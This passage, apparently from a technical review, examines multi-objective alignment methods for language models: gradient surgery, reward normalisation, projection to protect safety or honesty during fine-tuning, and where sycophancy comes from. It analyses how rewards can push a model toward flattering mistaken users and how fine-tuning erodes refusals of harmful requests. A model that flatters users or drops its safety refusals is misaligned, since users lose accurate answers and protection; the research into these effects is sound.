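On 60% of the 92,858 examples, the better summary was the longer one, so the two objectives had opposite labels. At the first DPO step, opposite labels give exactly opposite gradients. Let $a$ be the average gradient on the pairs where the objectives agree, and $b$ the average on the other pairs, labelled by quality. The two objectives' gradients are then:

$$g_{\text{quality}} = 0.4a + 0.6b, \qquad g_{\text{conciseness}} = 0.4a - 0.6b$$

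Any combination of these gradients is also a combination of $a$ and $b$. So at this step, RACO can only change how much the disputed pairs count relative to the agreed ones, which a weighted sum can also do. With equal weights, the disputed pairs cancel out. RACO can still use a different balance at every later step, and its results may depend on that.

Chen and colleagues also tested the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness on Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 billion parameters. GPT-5.1 compared the responses, with instructions to put harmlessness first. RACO won 53% to 77% of comparisons when helpfulness had a weight of 0.8, depending on the model and baseline, and 47% to 71% when the weights were equal. These percentages are all consistent with a test of only 83 prompts. If so, a 53% win rate would be indistinguishable from a tie.

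RACO has the best baseline of the three methods, because Chen and colleagues ran the weighted sum at the same five weights as RACO. But they also tuned RACO's $c$ for each kind of model, choosing values from 0.4 to 0.8, and the weighted sum has no such setting. At $c = 0.8$, the correction can lengthen the update by up to 80%, which could itself help unless the optimizer undoes the change in length.

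Their theory is another reason to want that comparison. For two objectives and a small enough learning rate, they prove that capping never weakens the guaranteed fall in the weighted loss at each step, and usually strengthens it, because the cap turns the correction toward $g_0$. By the same formula, the guarantee is strongest when the correction points exactly along $g_0$, and the update is then the weighted sum with a longer step. The theorem therefore supports capping CAGrad but gives no reason to prefer capped CAGrad to a weighted sum.

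### ORPG and gradients that already agree

Reinforcement learning methods usually add the rewards together and compute a single gradient. A common example is GRPO, which samples several responses to each prompt and favours those that score above the group's average. In *ORPG*, Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compute a separate gradient for each reward and choose how to combine the two from the angle between them:

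- If the gradients conflict and the objectives matter equally, ORPG applies PCGrad. If one objective has priority, ORPG leaves its gradient alone and projects only the other one.
- If the gradients do not conflict, ORPG builds a second version of the sum in which each gradient's length is replaced by its square root. It mixes a little of this into the plain sum, using a share equal to a quarter of the cosine, and keeps the length of the plain sum.

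A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was trained on rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness, and its scores were averaged over three sets of prompts. GDPO is a variant of GRPO that puts the rewards on a common scale before adding them.

| Method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 5.107 | 6.411 |
| GDPO | 5.174 | 6.435 |
| Separate gradients, plain sum | 5.193 | 6.695 |
| Separate gradients, PCGrad | 5.212 | 6.710 |
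| Separate gradients, CAGrad | 5.183 | 6.626 |
| ORPG without conflict correction | 5.563 | 6.859 |
| ORPG | 5.589 | 6.904 |

No gradient conflicts occurred in the PCGrad runs, so PCGrad made the same updates as the plain sum, and the small difference between their scores is noise. Almost all of ORPG's improvement over the plain sum comes from its rule for gradients that don't conflict. Some conflicts occurred late in training with the full ORPG method, but correcting them added only 0.026 to helpfulness and 0.045 to harmlessness.

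The rule for agreeing gradients barely turns the update, so it is hard to see why it helps so much. If one gradient is four times as long as the other and their cosine is 0.5, the rule turns the update by about one degree, the same as raising the shorter gradient's weight by 11%. With these settings, the rule can never turn the update by more than about 1.2 degrees. A small, consistent change could add up over a whole run, but a slightly different fixed weight might then work just as well. Fang and colleagues kept both reward weights at 1 and reported no search over weights.

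ORPG's average helpfulness score had a standard deviation of only 0.0004 across three training runs, compared with 0.073 for the plain sum. That is surprisingly little variation for separately trained models that sample their responses at random.

A second experiment rewarded correct answers to mathematics problems and responses of at most 4,000 tokens, with priority for correctness. ORPG raised accuracy from 65.5% to 66.7% and shortened responses by 19%, while GRPO lowered accuracy to 60.7%. But the plain sum of separate gradients reached 66.0% with even shorter responses, and scored marginally better than ORPG on a measure combining accuracy and length. Most of ORPG's advantage over GRPO therefore seems to come from features it shares with the plain sum, such as comparing lengths only among correct responses.

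### Nine methods on the same tasks

*Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (Lu and Jiang, 2026) compared nine existing methods. Four of them use the objectives' gradients (MGDA, GradNorm, Nash-MTL and FAMO, a faster form of adaptive weighting). The other five combine the rewards, the simplest by adding them with equal weights. The comparison did not include PCGrad or CAGrad. The main experiment used mathematics problems, with separate rewards for a correct answer, clear step-by-step structure and brevity.

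They count an objective as suffering interference if it falls from its peak by more than noise and by more than 15% of its range while another objective improves. They ran the nine methods and their own method, COVER, on three models with 1.5 to 1.7 billion parameters. Of the 30 runs, 19 showed interference, and accuracy was the objective that fell in every case. The model mattered more than the method, since 18 of those 19 runs used one of the two Qwen2.5 models. On the base version of Qwen2.5, MGDA had the largest fall in accuracy, 42 percentage points from its peak.

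On the Qwen3 model, only the equally weighted sum showed interference. This counts in favour of the gradient-based methods, but the interference disappeared when Lu and Jiang trained the same model with GRPO instead. In further tests at 7 to 8 billion parameters, accuracy fell substantially in a Qwen2.5, a Llama and a Ministral model, while a Qwen3 model improved on all three objectives.

Reinforcement learning can be unstable even with one reward, so Lu and Jiang also trained the Qwen2.5 base model on each objective alone. Accuracy ended at 0.535 when it was the only objective, compared with 0.359 when the model trained on all three with equal weights. Training for accuracy alone also raised the clarity score from 0.03 to 0.89. Training for brevity alone reduced responses to about two tokens and accuracy to zero.

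The brevity reward probably explains much of the harm. Responses shrank from 989 tokens to 113 under joint training, but averaged 505 after training for accuracy alone. The model may have stopped writing out reasoning it needed. A response earned the brevity reward if it was shorter than the average of all earlier training responses, so the threshold kept falling as the model wrote less. A fixed limit might have done less harm.

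Lu and Jiang also measured the cosines between the objectives' gradients. In all three models, the cosines were mostly zero or positive and moved toward zero during training. By the first-order rule, a step along the sum of such gradients should improve every objective, but accuracy still fell. An average can hide brief conflicts, but a method that acts only on negative cosines would have had little to correct here. The cause must be something the rule leaves out, such as curvature, the optimizer or the difference between training and test problems.

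### Fixed weights and the safety test

Lu and Jiang compared several fixed weights on only one task, IFEval, which checks whether a model follows precise instructions. The "helpfulness" reward for this task counts words, up to 150. The weights in the second row are 0.55 for helpfulness, 0.25 for following instructions and 0.20 for brevity.

| Method | Helpfulness | Following instructions | Brevity |
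|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.715 | 0.693 | 0.904 |
| More weight on helpfulness | 0.993 | 0.612 | 0.957 |
| MGDA | 1.000 | 0.541 | 0.959 |
| GradNorm | 0.921 | 0.675 | 0.772 |
| Nash-MTL | 0.628 | 0.674 | 0.961 |

The sum with more weight on helpfulness nearly matched MGDA on helpfulness and brevity, and did better on instruction following. This agrees with the supervised comparisons, in which tuned weights usually matched or beat multi-task optimizers. GradNorm and Nash-MTL offered different trade-offs, but their results varied too much between runs to tell whether they were better.

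The absence of interference in Lu and Jiang's safety test is weak evidence that helpfulness and harmlessness are compatible. They trained one Qwen2.5 model on PKU-SafeRLHF prompts, using only equal weights and COVER. They scored harmlessness with a classifier for toxic language, and the score was 0.999 both before and after training, so it had almost no room to rise. A model that politely explained how to do something dangerous could still have scored well. Lu and Jiang again measured helpfulness by word count.

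### When a reward rises or falls

To explain the interference, Lu and Jiang turn from gradients to the rewards themselves. Let $r(y)$ be the reward of response $y$ on one objective and $s(y)$ its combined score on all of them. They consider an idealized step that raises the average score, with a penalty for moving away from the current probabilities. The best such step multiplies the probability of each response by $e^{\eta s(y)}$ and then rescales the results to sum to 1. When $\eta$ is small, this gives:

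$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y) \approx \pi(y)\big[1 + \eta\,(s(y) - \bar s)\big]$$

Here $\bar s$ is the average score, so responses with above-average scores become more likely. Multiplying the change in each probability by $r(y)$ and adding up over all responses gives the change in the average reward:

$$\Delta\,\mathbb{E}[r] \approx \eta \sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y)\,(s(y) - \bar s) = \eta\,\text{Cov}(r, s)$$

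An objective improves if the responses that do well on it also tend to have high combined scores, and gets worse if they tend to have low ones. With many prompts, the change depends on the covariance between the objective's score and the combined score, averaged over the prompts.

Suppose a model answers a mistaken user in two ways, equally often. One answer is an honest correction, with an honesty reward of 1 and a combined score of 0.4. The other is flattery, with an honesty reward of 0 and a combined score of 0.6. Both averages are 0.5, so the covariance is:

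$$\tfrac12(0.5)(-0.1) + \tfrac12(-0.5)(0.1) = -0.05$$

With a step size of 1, the rule predicts that the average honesty reward will fall from 0.50 to 0.45, and the exact update gives almost the same result. After ten such steps, the average reward is about 0.12.

These scores could come from a weight of 0.25 on honesty and 0.75 on warmth, if the warmth rewards are 0.2 for the correction and 0.8 for the flattery. Raising the honesty weight above 0.375 increases honesty but reduces warmth. With only these two answers, no choice of weights improves both. PCGrad can't either, because the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions. A warm, honest correction would solve the problem, but reinforcement learning can make it more common only if the model already produces one occasionally.

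The rule only partly predicted what happened in real training. On IFEval, the covariance for helpfulness was negative on 42% of prompts, far more often than for the other objectives, and helpfulness fell by 0.04 while instruction following rose by 0.19. But the average covariance for helpfulness was slightly positive, so the rule strictly predicted a small rise. On the mathematics problems, the covariance for accuracy was almost never negative, but accuracy still fell from 0.50 to 0.36. In a summarization task, the covariance for coverage of the source's main points was negative on only 2% of prompts, but coverage fell from 0.24 to 0.05.

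Lu and Jiang attribute these failures to the fact that the rule covers only one step at a time. The idealized step also changes each prompt's probabilities separately, whereas a real step changes parameters that all prompts share. The rule therefore omits the kind of interference that gradient dot products are meant to measure.

They offer a separate theory for the differences between models, in which training stalls more easily if a model gives little probability to the best response or if the contributions of different tokens cancel out. Calculating the quantities in this theory takes too much computation for large models, so the theory remains untested.

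### COVER's effect on declining objectives

COVER uses the covariance to adjust the weights during training. For each objective, it keeps a moving average $\bar c$ of the covariance between the reward and the training signal, and compares it with a target $c^*$. If the average is below the target, the weight $\lambda$ goes up:

$$\log \lambda \leftarrow \log \lambda + \eta_\lambda \max(0,\; c^* - \bar c)$$

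On the mathematics problems, targets within the covariance's usual range made no clear difference. The covariance never reached the highest target for accuracy, 0.40, so COVER raised the weight on accuracy at every step until it made up 74% of the total. Accuracy ended at 0.435, compared with 0.358 for equal weights, while the brevity score fell from 0.959 to 0.859. COVER was in effect following a schedule of rising weights, but Lu and Jiang did not test a schedule set in advance or a fixed weight of 74%, either of which might have worked as well.

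In a programming task, the share of programs that passed their tests fell from 56.5% to 47.5% with COVER and to 42.4% without it, though brevity was again somewhat worse with COVER. COVER could not prevent the collapse in coverage of summaries, which fell by nearly half within the first ten steps, before the weights had changed much. With a 7-billion-parameter model, only one of the four targets reliably improved accuracy on the mathematics problems.

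COVER also can't distinguish an objective that is training poorly from one with nothing left to gain, because the covariance is small in both cases. In the safety test, it raised the weight on harmlessness at every step, to about 71% of the total, although harmlessness was already at 0.999.

### Perpendicular gradients in search agents

*Reasoning and Tool-use Compete in Agentic RL* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) found interference between two skills whose gradients were nearly perpendicular. The researchers trained models to answer questions by alternating between reasoning and searching for documents, using a single reward for the final answer to train both skills. They then computed separate gradients for the reasoning tokens and the search-query tokens. For each skill, the gradients from different attempts pointed in similar directions, but the reasoning gradients were nearly perpendicular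 to the search gradients.

Li and colleagues argue that adding the gradients produces a compromise that is poor for both skills. The first-order rule gives this only limited support. If the gradients are perpendicular, a step along their sum improves each skill as much as a step along that skill's own gradient. Progress slows only if the optimizer fixes the length of the update. If the two gradients are equally long, it then slows by 29%, which some extra training could make up for.

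Their main measure of interference also has a flaw. They trained one model only on the reasoning tokens, one only on the search tokens and one on both, then compared the log-odds $z$ of a correct answer to each question:

$$\text{interaction} = z_{\text{both}} - z_{\text{reasoning}} - z_{\text{search}} + z_{\text{base}}$$

If the base model answers a question correctly half the time and each specialized model 98% of the time, the jointly trained model would have to be right 99.96% of the time to avoid a negative result, which counts as interference. Fifty answers per question are too few to measure a success rate that high. Most of the apparent interference occurred on easy questions, so this ceiling effect may explain much of it.

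The benchmark results are more convincing. The researchers' remedy, DART, freezes the original model and adds two small sets of trainable parameters, one active during reasoning and one during search. This raised the average score of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 chat model on seven question-answering benchmarks from 0.336 to 0.399. A single shared set with the same total capacity did about as well as ordinary joint training, while DART did nearly as well as two separate models. Sharing parameters therefore seems to have hurt both skills even though their gradients did not conflict. Values would be harder to assign to separate parameters, because a model expresses warmth and honesty in the same words.

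### Putting rewards on a common scale

GDPO is simpler than gradient surgery and needs no separate gradients. GRPO adds up the rewards of each response, subtracts the group's average and divides by its standard deviation. GDPO does this for each reward separately before adding. The difference matters when the rewards have different scales, as in this group of four responses:

| Response | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | GRPO signal | GDPO signal |
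|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unhelpful and harmful | 0 | 0 | −1.09 | −2 |
| Unhelpful but harmless | 0 | 1 | −0.90 | 0 |
| Helpful but harmful | 10 | 0 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Helpful and harmless | 10 | 1 | 1.09 | 2 |

GRPO strongly reinforces the harmful response that is helpful, because helpfulness varies ten times as much as harmlessness. GDPO gives the two rewards equal weight. This raises the covariance between harmlessness and the training signal from 0.05 to 0.5, or to 0.35 if GDPO's signal is scaled to the same overall spread as GRPO's. With that scaling, by the covariance rule, harmlessness should improve about seven times as fast as under GRPO, and helpfulness 29% more slowly.

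In Fang and colleagues' tests, GDPO was only slightly better than GRPO on helpfulness and harmlessness. The two rewards seem to have been on a similar scale already, which would have left little to correct. On mathematics, GDPO shortened responses from 1,568 tokens to 1,392, but accuracy fell from 60.7% to 59.3%. Developers may not always want equal scales, especially when one objective should have priority. Normalization can also turn small classifier errors into a strong training signal when every response in a group is almost perfectly harmless, because it divides by a tiny standard deviation.

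## Can projection protect values that are not being trained?

When a developer trains a model only for warmth, nothing in the update stops its honesty from changing. Projection methods address this by estimating which directions matter for the behavior that should stay the same and removing those directions from each update. Researchers report good results with three such methods, but mostly for protecting refusals or general skills rather than values such as honesty and warmth.

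### Removing part of each update

The usual recipe has five steps:

1. Collect examples of what the model should keep doing, such as honest answers.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss on these examples, or record the model's activations on them.
3. Turn the results into perpendicular directions of length 1, which form the columns of a matrix $U$.
4. At every training step, subtract the part of the target's gradient $g$ that lies along those directions.
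5. Recompute the directions now and then, because they change as the model trains.

Step 4 replaces the gradient with:

$$\tilde g = g - U U^\top g$$

In the two-parameter example, suppose A is the target, with gradient $(1, 0)$, and B is the value to protect, with gradient $(-0.5, 1)$. The projected gradient is $(0.8, 0.4)$, the same as PCGrad would compute for A. At a learning rate of 0.1, A's loss falls by 0.08 instead of 0.1. B's loss stays the same to first order instead of rising by 0.05.

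Protecting one direction reduces the target's first-order progress by a fraction equal to the squared cosine between the two gradients. The squared cosine is 0.2 here, so A loses a fifth of its progress. If the cosine were 0.1, A would lose 1%.

Projection can prevent training from harming a value by removing the part of the training gradient that conflicts with the value's gradient, as PCGrad does. Keeping the value fixed requires removing the whole component along the value's gradient, whether it would strengthen or weaken the value. An optimizer such as Adam can also bring back part of the removed component when it rescales the projected gradient.

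### SafeGrad and harmful customer data

Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGrad*, consider a company that fine-tunes its model on customers' data, some of which may be harmful. The company has a small set of harmful prompts for which it wants safe answers. At each step, SafeGrad computes one gradient for the customer's task and another for safety. If they conflict, it projects the task gradient, then adds the safety gradient with weight $\rho$:

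$$g_{\text{final}} = g_{\text{task}} - \frac{g_{\text{task}} \cdot g_{\text{safe}}}{\lVert g_{\text{safe}} \rVert^2}\, g_{\text{safe}} + \rho\, g_{\text{safe}}$$

SafeGrad therefore trains for safety as well as protecting it. Its safety loss measures how far the model's predictions on the safety prompts have drifted from the original model's.

The main test trained a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model to classify the sentiment of short texts, with harmful examples making up 5% to 25% of the data. The table gives averages over five such mixtures. SafeInstr adds safety examples to the training data, and PTST uses a safety prompt only after training.

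| Method | Harmful answers | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 49.4% | 94.3% |
| SafeInstr | 22.8% | 94.2% |
| PTST | 11.7% | 93.4% |
| SafeGrad | 4.0% | 93.7% |

This is strong protection with little loss of performance on the target, but it is unclear how much of it comes from projection. Yi and colleagues do not report a run that uses the same safety loss without projection. In the nearest comparison, SafeGrad uses an ordinary supervised safety loss. With 20% harmful data, 11.7% of its answers were harmful, compared with 32.7% for SafeInstr. But SafeInstr mixed 100 safety examples into 1,000 customer examples, while SafeGrad gave the two gradients equal weight. Safety therefore counted about ten times as much under SafeGrad, which could explain the difference without any projection.

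The missing baseline matters because, as the formula shows, projection only adds more of the safety gradient when the two gradients conflict. With 25% harmful data, the cosine between the gradients was −0.05, so if they were equally long, projecting would be the same as raising $\rho$ from 1 to 1.05. Projection has a larger effect when the safety gradient is much shorter than the other, as it probably is early in training, since the drift loss has zero gradient at the original model.

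### Null-space projection

Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, train for safety with reinforcement learning and protect general skills such as mathematics and coding, rather than the reverse. Their method, NSPO, uses activations to choose the protected directions.

Suppose a layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix $W$, and the columns of $K$ hold the inputs it receives on general text. If training changes the matrix by $\Delta$ and $\Delta K = 0$, then:

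$$(W + \Delta)K = WK$$

The layer's outputs on that text stay the same however large $\Delta$ is, which is stronger than a first-order guarantee. If this holds in every layer and the other parameters stay frozen, the whole network's outputs on the reference text also stay the same.

The parameter gradients of the safety and reference examples are therefore perpendicular in the layer, even if their activation gradients conflict.

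Real inputs vary at least slightly in almost every direction, so few updates satisfy the condition exactly. NSPO computes the eigenvectors of $KK^\top$ from 1,000 general examples and allows updates only along those with eigenvalues below 0.0005, so the guarantee is approximate.

Training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with NSPO reduced harmful answers on one benchmark from 13.8% to 0.5%. Accuracy on school mathematics rose from 81.7% to 82.0%, and the programming score barely changed. In Llama 3, harmful answers on the same benchmark fell from 7.5% to 0.2%, but the win rate on a test of instruction following also fell, from 96.2% to 93.2%.

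NSPO has the cleanest ablation of the three methods. It is GRPO with projection added and the usual penalty for drift removed, and Niu and colleagues also ran GRPO with neither projection nor the penalty. The model trained with neither became safe but lost much of its general ability, whereas NSPO kept most of it. Standard GRPO, which includes the penalty, kept its general ability but improved less on safety. Niu and colleagues used the default penalty strength, so a weaker penalty might have come closer to NSPO's balance of safety and general ability.

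### Protecting two gradient directions

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, also protect skills during safety training, but they use parameter gradients. Their method, orthogonal gradient projection for safety alignment (OGPSA), needs only 200 examples of helpful answers and 200 of truthful ones. The gradient on each set gives one direction, and OGPSA removes both directions from every safety gradient. It recomputes the directions every five steps for DPO and every 30 for supervised fine-tuning. They prove that the projected step is the steepest one for safety among those that leave the losses on the two sets unchanged to first order.

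The main result is an "average gain" over the original model, which is the average percentage change across ten benchmarks. With supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO, OGPSA raised this score from 34.0 to 42.7 for Qwen2.5 and from 19.7 to 33.0 for Llama 3.1. Because each change is measured relative to the original score, benchmarks with low starting scores dominate the average. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, the original Qwen model answered only 3.3% correctly. Safety training reduced this to 0.5% without OGPSA and to 3.0% with it. That difference accounts for 7.5 of the 8.8 points OGPSA added for Qwen. For Llama, SimpleQA accounts for more than the entire improvement.

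The results on IFEval, which tests how well models follow precise instructions, are more convincing. Qwen scored 64.3 originally, 51.9 after ordinary safety training and 64.0 with OGPSA. For Llama, the scores were 67.3, 43.3 and 57.7. OGPSA did little harm to Qwen's safety, but Llama's refusals of toxic requests fell from 59.4% to 45.8%.

Several ablations on Qwen used DPO alone. StrongReject measures resistance to attempts to get around a model's refusals, and HHH measures general helpfulness.

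| Protected directions | StrongReject | SimpleQA | IFEval | HHH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.6 | 1.57 | 63.2 | 87.5 |
| Helpful answers | 72.8 | 1.94 | 62.5 | 88.7 |
| Truthful answers | 70.7 | 3.17 | 61.7 | 87.5 |
| Both | 72.6 | 3.35 | 63.4 | 90.7 |
| Both, never recomputed | 65.1 | 1.50 | 60.8 | 89.0 |

The table suggests that protection is fairly specific, since helpful examples did little for factual accuracy. But another test suggests that protection is less specific. When Sun and colleagues replaced both reference sets with 200 mathematics problems during supervised fine-tuning, the SimpleQA score rose from 0.79% to 3.44%, almost as high as with the original sets. Perhaps all these examples protect a general tendency to answer instead of refusing. Removing a direction computed from unrelated text would be a useful control.

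The improvement in StrongReject under projection is also odd, because projection can only slow first-order progress on safety. Some differences may be noise, since the study gives no error bars and what seems to be the same supervised model has an HHH score of 90.0 in one table and 87.1 in another.

OGPSA also did better overall than adding 10,000 general examples to the safety data. In the two-stage Qwen runs, data mixing gave a slightly higher SimpleQA score, but its StrongReject score was 73.2, compared with 97.1 for OGPSA. In a timed supervised run, data mixing took about four hours and OGPSA about three. But the researchers tried only one mixture, with equal amounts of safety and general data. A smaller share of general data might have preserved more safety and taken less time.

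Neither NSPO's nor OGPSA's tests directly measured whether the models refused harmless requests. The XSTest benchmark was designed to measure this, but Sun and colleagues used only its unsafe prompts.

### Separating values after training

Another approach trains a separate copy of the model for each value, then combines the changes in their parameters. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Value Alignment for LLMs via Value Decorrelation and Extrapolation*, try to make those changes independent first. Let $\theta_i$ be the parameter change from DPO on value $i$. They train the values in sequence and penalize dependence on earlier changes:

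$$\min_{\theta_i}\; L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta_i) + \alpha \sum_{j<i} \text{HSIC}(\theta_i, \theta_j)$$

HSIC measures statistical dependence, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. The method then adds the changes with different weights and keeps the combinations with the best trade-offs on validation data. The paper reports better trade-offs between values such as helpfulness and harmlessness than competing methods achieve.

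Xu and colleagues define interference as the average dot product of two values' gradients, but their training objective doesn't use it. They interpret a large dot product as strong interference, although by the first-order rule a large positive one means training one value also improves the other. Their method thus assumes that dependent parameter changes cause interference.

Parameter changes can interfere even when they are perpendicular. In the two-parameter example, separate steps change the parameters by $(-0.1, 0)$ for A and $(0.05, -0.1)$ for B. Adding them lowers A's loss by 0.05 and B's by 0.075. If training forces B's change to be perpendicular to A's, it becomes $(0, -0.1)$. Together, the changes then lower A's loss by 0.1 and B's by only 0.05. A benefits because its change came first, but that change harms B as much as before, and B's change no longer includes the 0.05 increase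 in the first parameter that partly offset the harm.

Agarwal and Choudhury (2026), in *Geometry of Values*, also work with parameter changes, which they call task vectors. They trained small Llama models on dilemmas that set honesty, justice and autonomy against each other in pairs. If adding a task vector makes a model prefer honesty to justice, subtracting it should make the model prefer justice. In practice, subtracting it produced garbage, apparently because the vector also contained the skill of answering in the right format.

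To separate the two, they averaged the task vectors of two models trained on opposite preferences. The preferences should roughly cancel, leaving a vector $d$ for following the format. They removed this direction from the original task vector $\Delta$:

$$\Delta_{\text{pref}} = \Delta - \frac{\Delta \cdot d}{\lVert d \rVert^2}\, d$$

Subtracting $\Delta_{\text{pref}}$ while adding some of $d$ reversed the preference. The reversed 3-billion-parameter models usually kept at least 97% of the accuracy of models trained directly on the opposite preference. A projection can therefore separate a preference from a skill, at least when the developer has models trained on both sides of a dilemma.

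Agarwal and Choudhury tried to combine preferences by adding their vectors. The vectors for "honesty over justice" and "justice over autonomy" should add up to "honesty over autonomy," but the combined models chose almost at random. The preference vectors were nearly perpendicular. If each value had its own vector, equal in length and perpendicular to the others, those two preference vectors would be 120 degrees apart, because one lowers justice and the other raises it. The models may therefore have learned how to settle each kind of dilemma rather than a shared value of justice. Agarwal and Choudhury did not measure gradients or test whether training on one pair of values changed preferences between other pairs.

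### Values nobody listed

All these methods require the developer to name what should stay the same. When Arora and colleagues trained models for creativity, the models refused harmful requests less often. A developer who had listed only honesty and accuracy would have had no direction for protecting refusals. The test with mathematics problems suggests that broad reference data may help, but nobody has established how far this protection extends.

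Naming a value may also not be enough to protect it, because a few hundred examples give only one rough estimate of its gradient. In the preventative steering experiments, removing the gradient component along one "evil" direction barely reduced the trait.

Of the three projection methods, OGPSA comes closest to protecting values because it uses truthful and helpful examples, but SimpleQA measures factual knowledge more than honesty. A direct test would be to train a model for warmth while protecting honesty and caution, then check many other values the developer had not listed.

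### Why protection wears off

A first-order guarantee holds only for small steps. If the curvature of B's loss along the projected step in the example were 10, B's loss would still rise by 0.04. The protected gradient also changes during training, which probably explains why SimpleQA accuracy ended at 1.50%, no better than without protection, when OGPSA never recomputed its directions, even though the DPO run lasted only about 78 steps. Recomputing them every ten steps raised accuracy to 2.91%, and every two steps to 3.49%.

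Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, give a theory of how safety can deteriorate even if the first step avoids all the directions that matter for it. Let $g$ be the initial gradient of the fine-tuning loss and $H$ its curvature. After a short training time $t$, the parameters have moved by approximately:

$$-t\,g + \frac{t^2}{2}\,Hg$$

Even if $g$ has no component along the sensitive directions, $Hg$ can have one, and movement along those directions then grows as $t^2$, where $t$ is the training time. Near a point where the model is already optimal for safety, damage grows as the square of that movement, or $t^4$, so doubling the training time would multiply the damage by 16.

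This theorem applies to ordinary training that happens to start in a safe direction. If a projection removes the same directions at every step, plain gradient descent never moves along them, so the fourth-power law doesn't show that repeated projection must fail. Protection can still fail because other directions become important, as Springer and colleagues also warn. They did not measure the curvature term in their experiments, which they consider would take too much compute.

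Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, give more direct evidence that low initial conflict is not enough. They started with a Llama 3.1 model that refused every harmful request in their test. After they fine-tuned it on 100 random harmless examples, it complied with 83% of those requests. When they instead chose the harmless examples with the least conflict, it still complied with 54% or 62%, depending on how they measured conflict. In another model, the examples selected using one of these measures did more damage than random ones.

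The training was fairly aggressive, and similar runs also reduced general knowledge considerably. After training on 100 harmless examples, 10 safety examples were enough to restore refusals. For behaviour that is easy to demonstrate, a short round of repair training afterwards could therefore be a low-effort alternative to projection.

### Protected values and the target

Every protected direction leaves less room for the target. If the directions are perpendicular to each other, the target keeps a share of its first-order progress equal to one minus the sum of its gradient's squared cosines with them. A hundred directions with cosines of 0.1 would use up the entire gradient. With cosines of 0.006, like those Bach and colleagues measured across all parameters, a hundred directions would reduce progress by less than half a percent. NSPO removes far more directions, and its results show the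 loss of progress on the target. As the number of reference examples rose from 500 to 2,000, the model kept more of its skills but became less safe.

Sometimes the protected behaviour and the target behaviour depend on the same directions. In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on mathematics problems mixed with 20% harmful examples. They removed the part of the total parameter change that lay along the main directions of earlier alignment training. Harmfulness fell, but so did mathematical accuracy. Removing random directions reduced harmfulness about as quickly and did less damage to accuracy, so the alignment directions they tested were not specific to safety. Other projections might work better, since they projected the finished change rather than each training step.

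No method can keep a value fixed if that value is part of the training target. In Agarwal and Choudhury's dilemmas, choosing honesty over autonomy always means giving up autonomy. A reply can be both kind and accurate, so warmth and honesty do not have to conflict. But if the training examples show warmth mainly by validating users' mistakes, a projection that blocks the validation also blocks much of what those examples teach about warmth.

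## What else could make values move together?

If the warm responses in a training set also flatter the user, a model can learn flattery from them without any conflict between gradients. Spillover could also come from the reward model, from the way a language model represents values, from broad habits being easier to learn than narrow ones, from limited capacity, or from prompts that force a choice. Most of these explanations have some experimental support, and most predict something that gradient interference does not.

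### Training data that carry several values

A popular explanation for sycophancy is that people prefer responses that agree with them, so preference data teach models to agree. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) checked this in three datasets of human judgments. A language model graded how strongly each response agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often people preferred the more agreeable response than the less agreeable one.

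| Dataset | All comparisons | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement is weak, and it is often strongest where agreement is appropriate. Chatbot Arena is a partial exception, because its voters clearly favoured agreement with invalid moral claims. A model could still learn a general habit of agreeing from examples in which the user is right, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not test this by training models on the datasets.

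From a list of 3,602 values, the researchers picked 20, including supportiveness and empathy, that seemed likely to make an automated judge favour sycophantic responses. Claude Opus wrote two scoring guides for each value, one emphasizing the value and the other its opposite. The instructions never mentioned sycophancy, but the guide for supportiveness rewarded validating the user's views, and the one for social harmony rewarded avoiding corrections even when the user was wrong. The researchers then used GRPO to train a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on automated judgments based on each guide.

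After 1,000 steps, the models trained to emphasize a value agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases, compared with 36.9% for those trained on the opposites and 37.9% for a neutral judge. The difference is small, but it was positive for all 20 values and grew throughout training. For 20 values picked at random, it was positive for some and negative for others. The spillover therefore seems to have come from what the scoring guides rewarded.

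A researcher could separate the effect of the data from that of gradient interference by holding the second value constant in the training pairs. In training for warmth, for example, the chosen response would be warmer than the rejected one but equally accurate and equally willing to correct the user. If honesty still fell, the visible content of the pairs would not be enough to explain it. The experiment by Liu and colleagues rules out shared examples as the cause, because each of their 49 values had its own 4,000 preference pairs, with no overlap between the sets. But the pairs were chosen only for a clear gap on one value, so the responses could still differ on others.

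Conflicting labels have a particularly simple effect on gradients. In *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment*, Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) write the DPO gradient for a pair of responses as:

$$g_k = (q - Y_k)\,h$$

Here $q$ is the probability that the first response is better, according to the current model's DPO scores. $Y_k$ is 1 if objective $k$ prefers the first response and 0 if it prefers the second. The vector $h$ is the same for every objective. If $q$ is 0.7, an objective that prefers the first response has the gradient $-0.3h$, and one that prefers the second has $0.7h$. The cosine between two objectives' gradients on a single pair is 1 if they prefer the same response and −1 if they don't, so it adds no information to the labels. Measuring gradient conflict can add information only when the gradients come from different pairs.

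Vu and colleagues found that dropping pairs on which the objectives disagree made results worse. Their method chooses which pairs to label by looking for those that the current model probably ranks wrongly for some objective and whose gradient directions are new to that objective. Conflicting pairs often qualify, because any ranking of them is wrong for at least one objective. When the researchers excluded all such pairs and spent the same labelling budget on others, the average reward fell in all nine combinations of model and dataset, though most of the differences were small.

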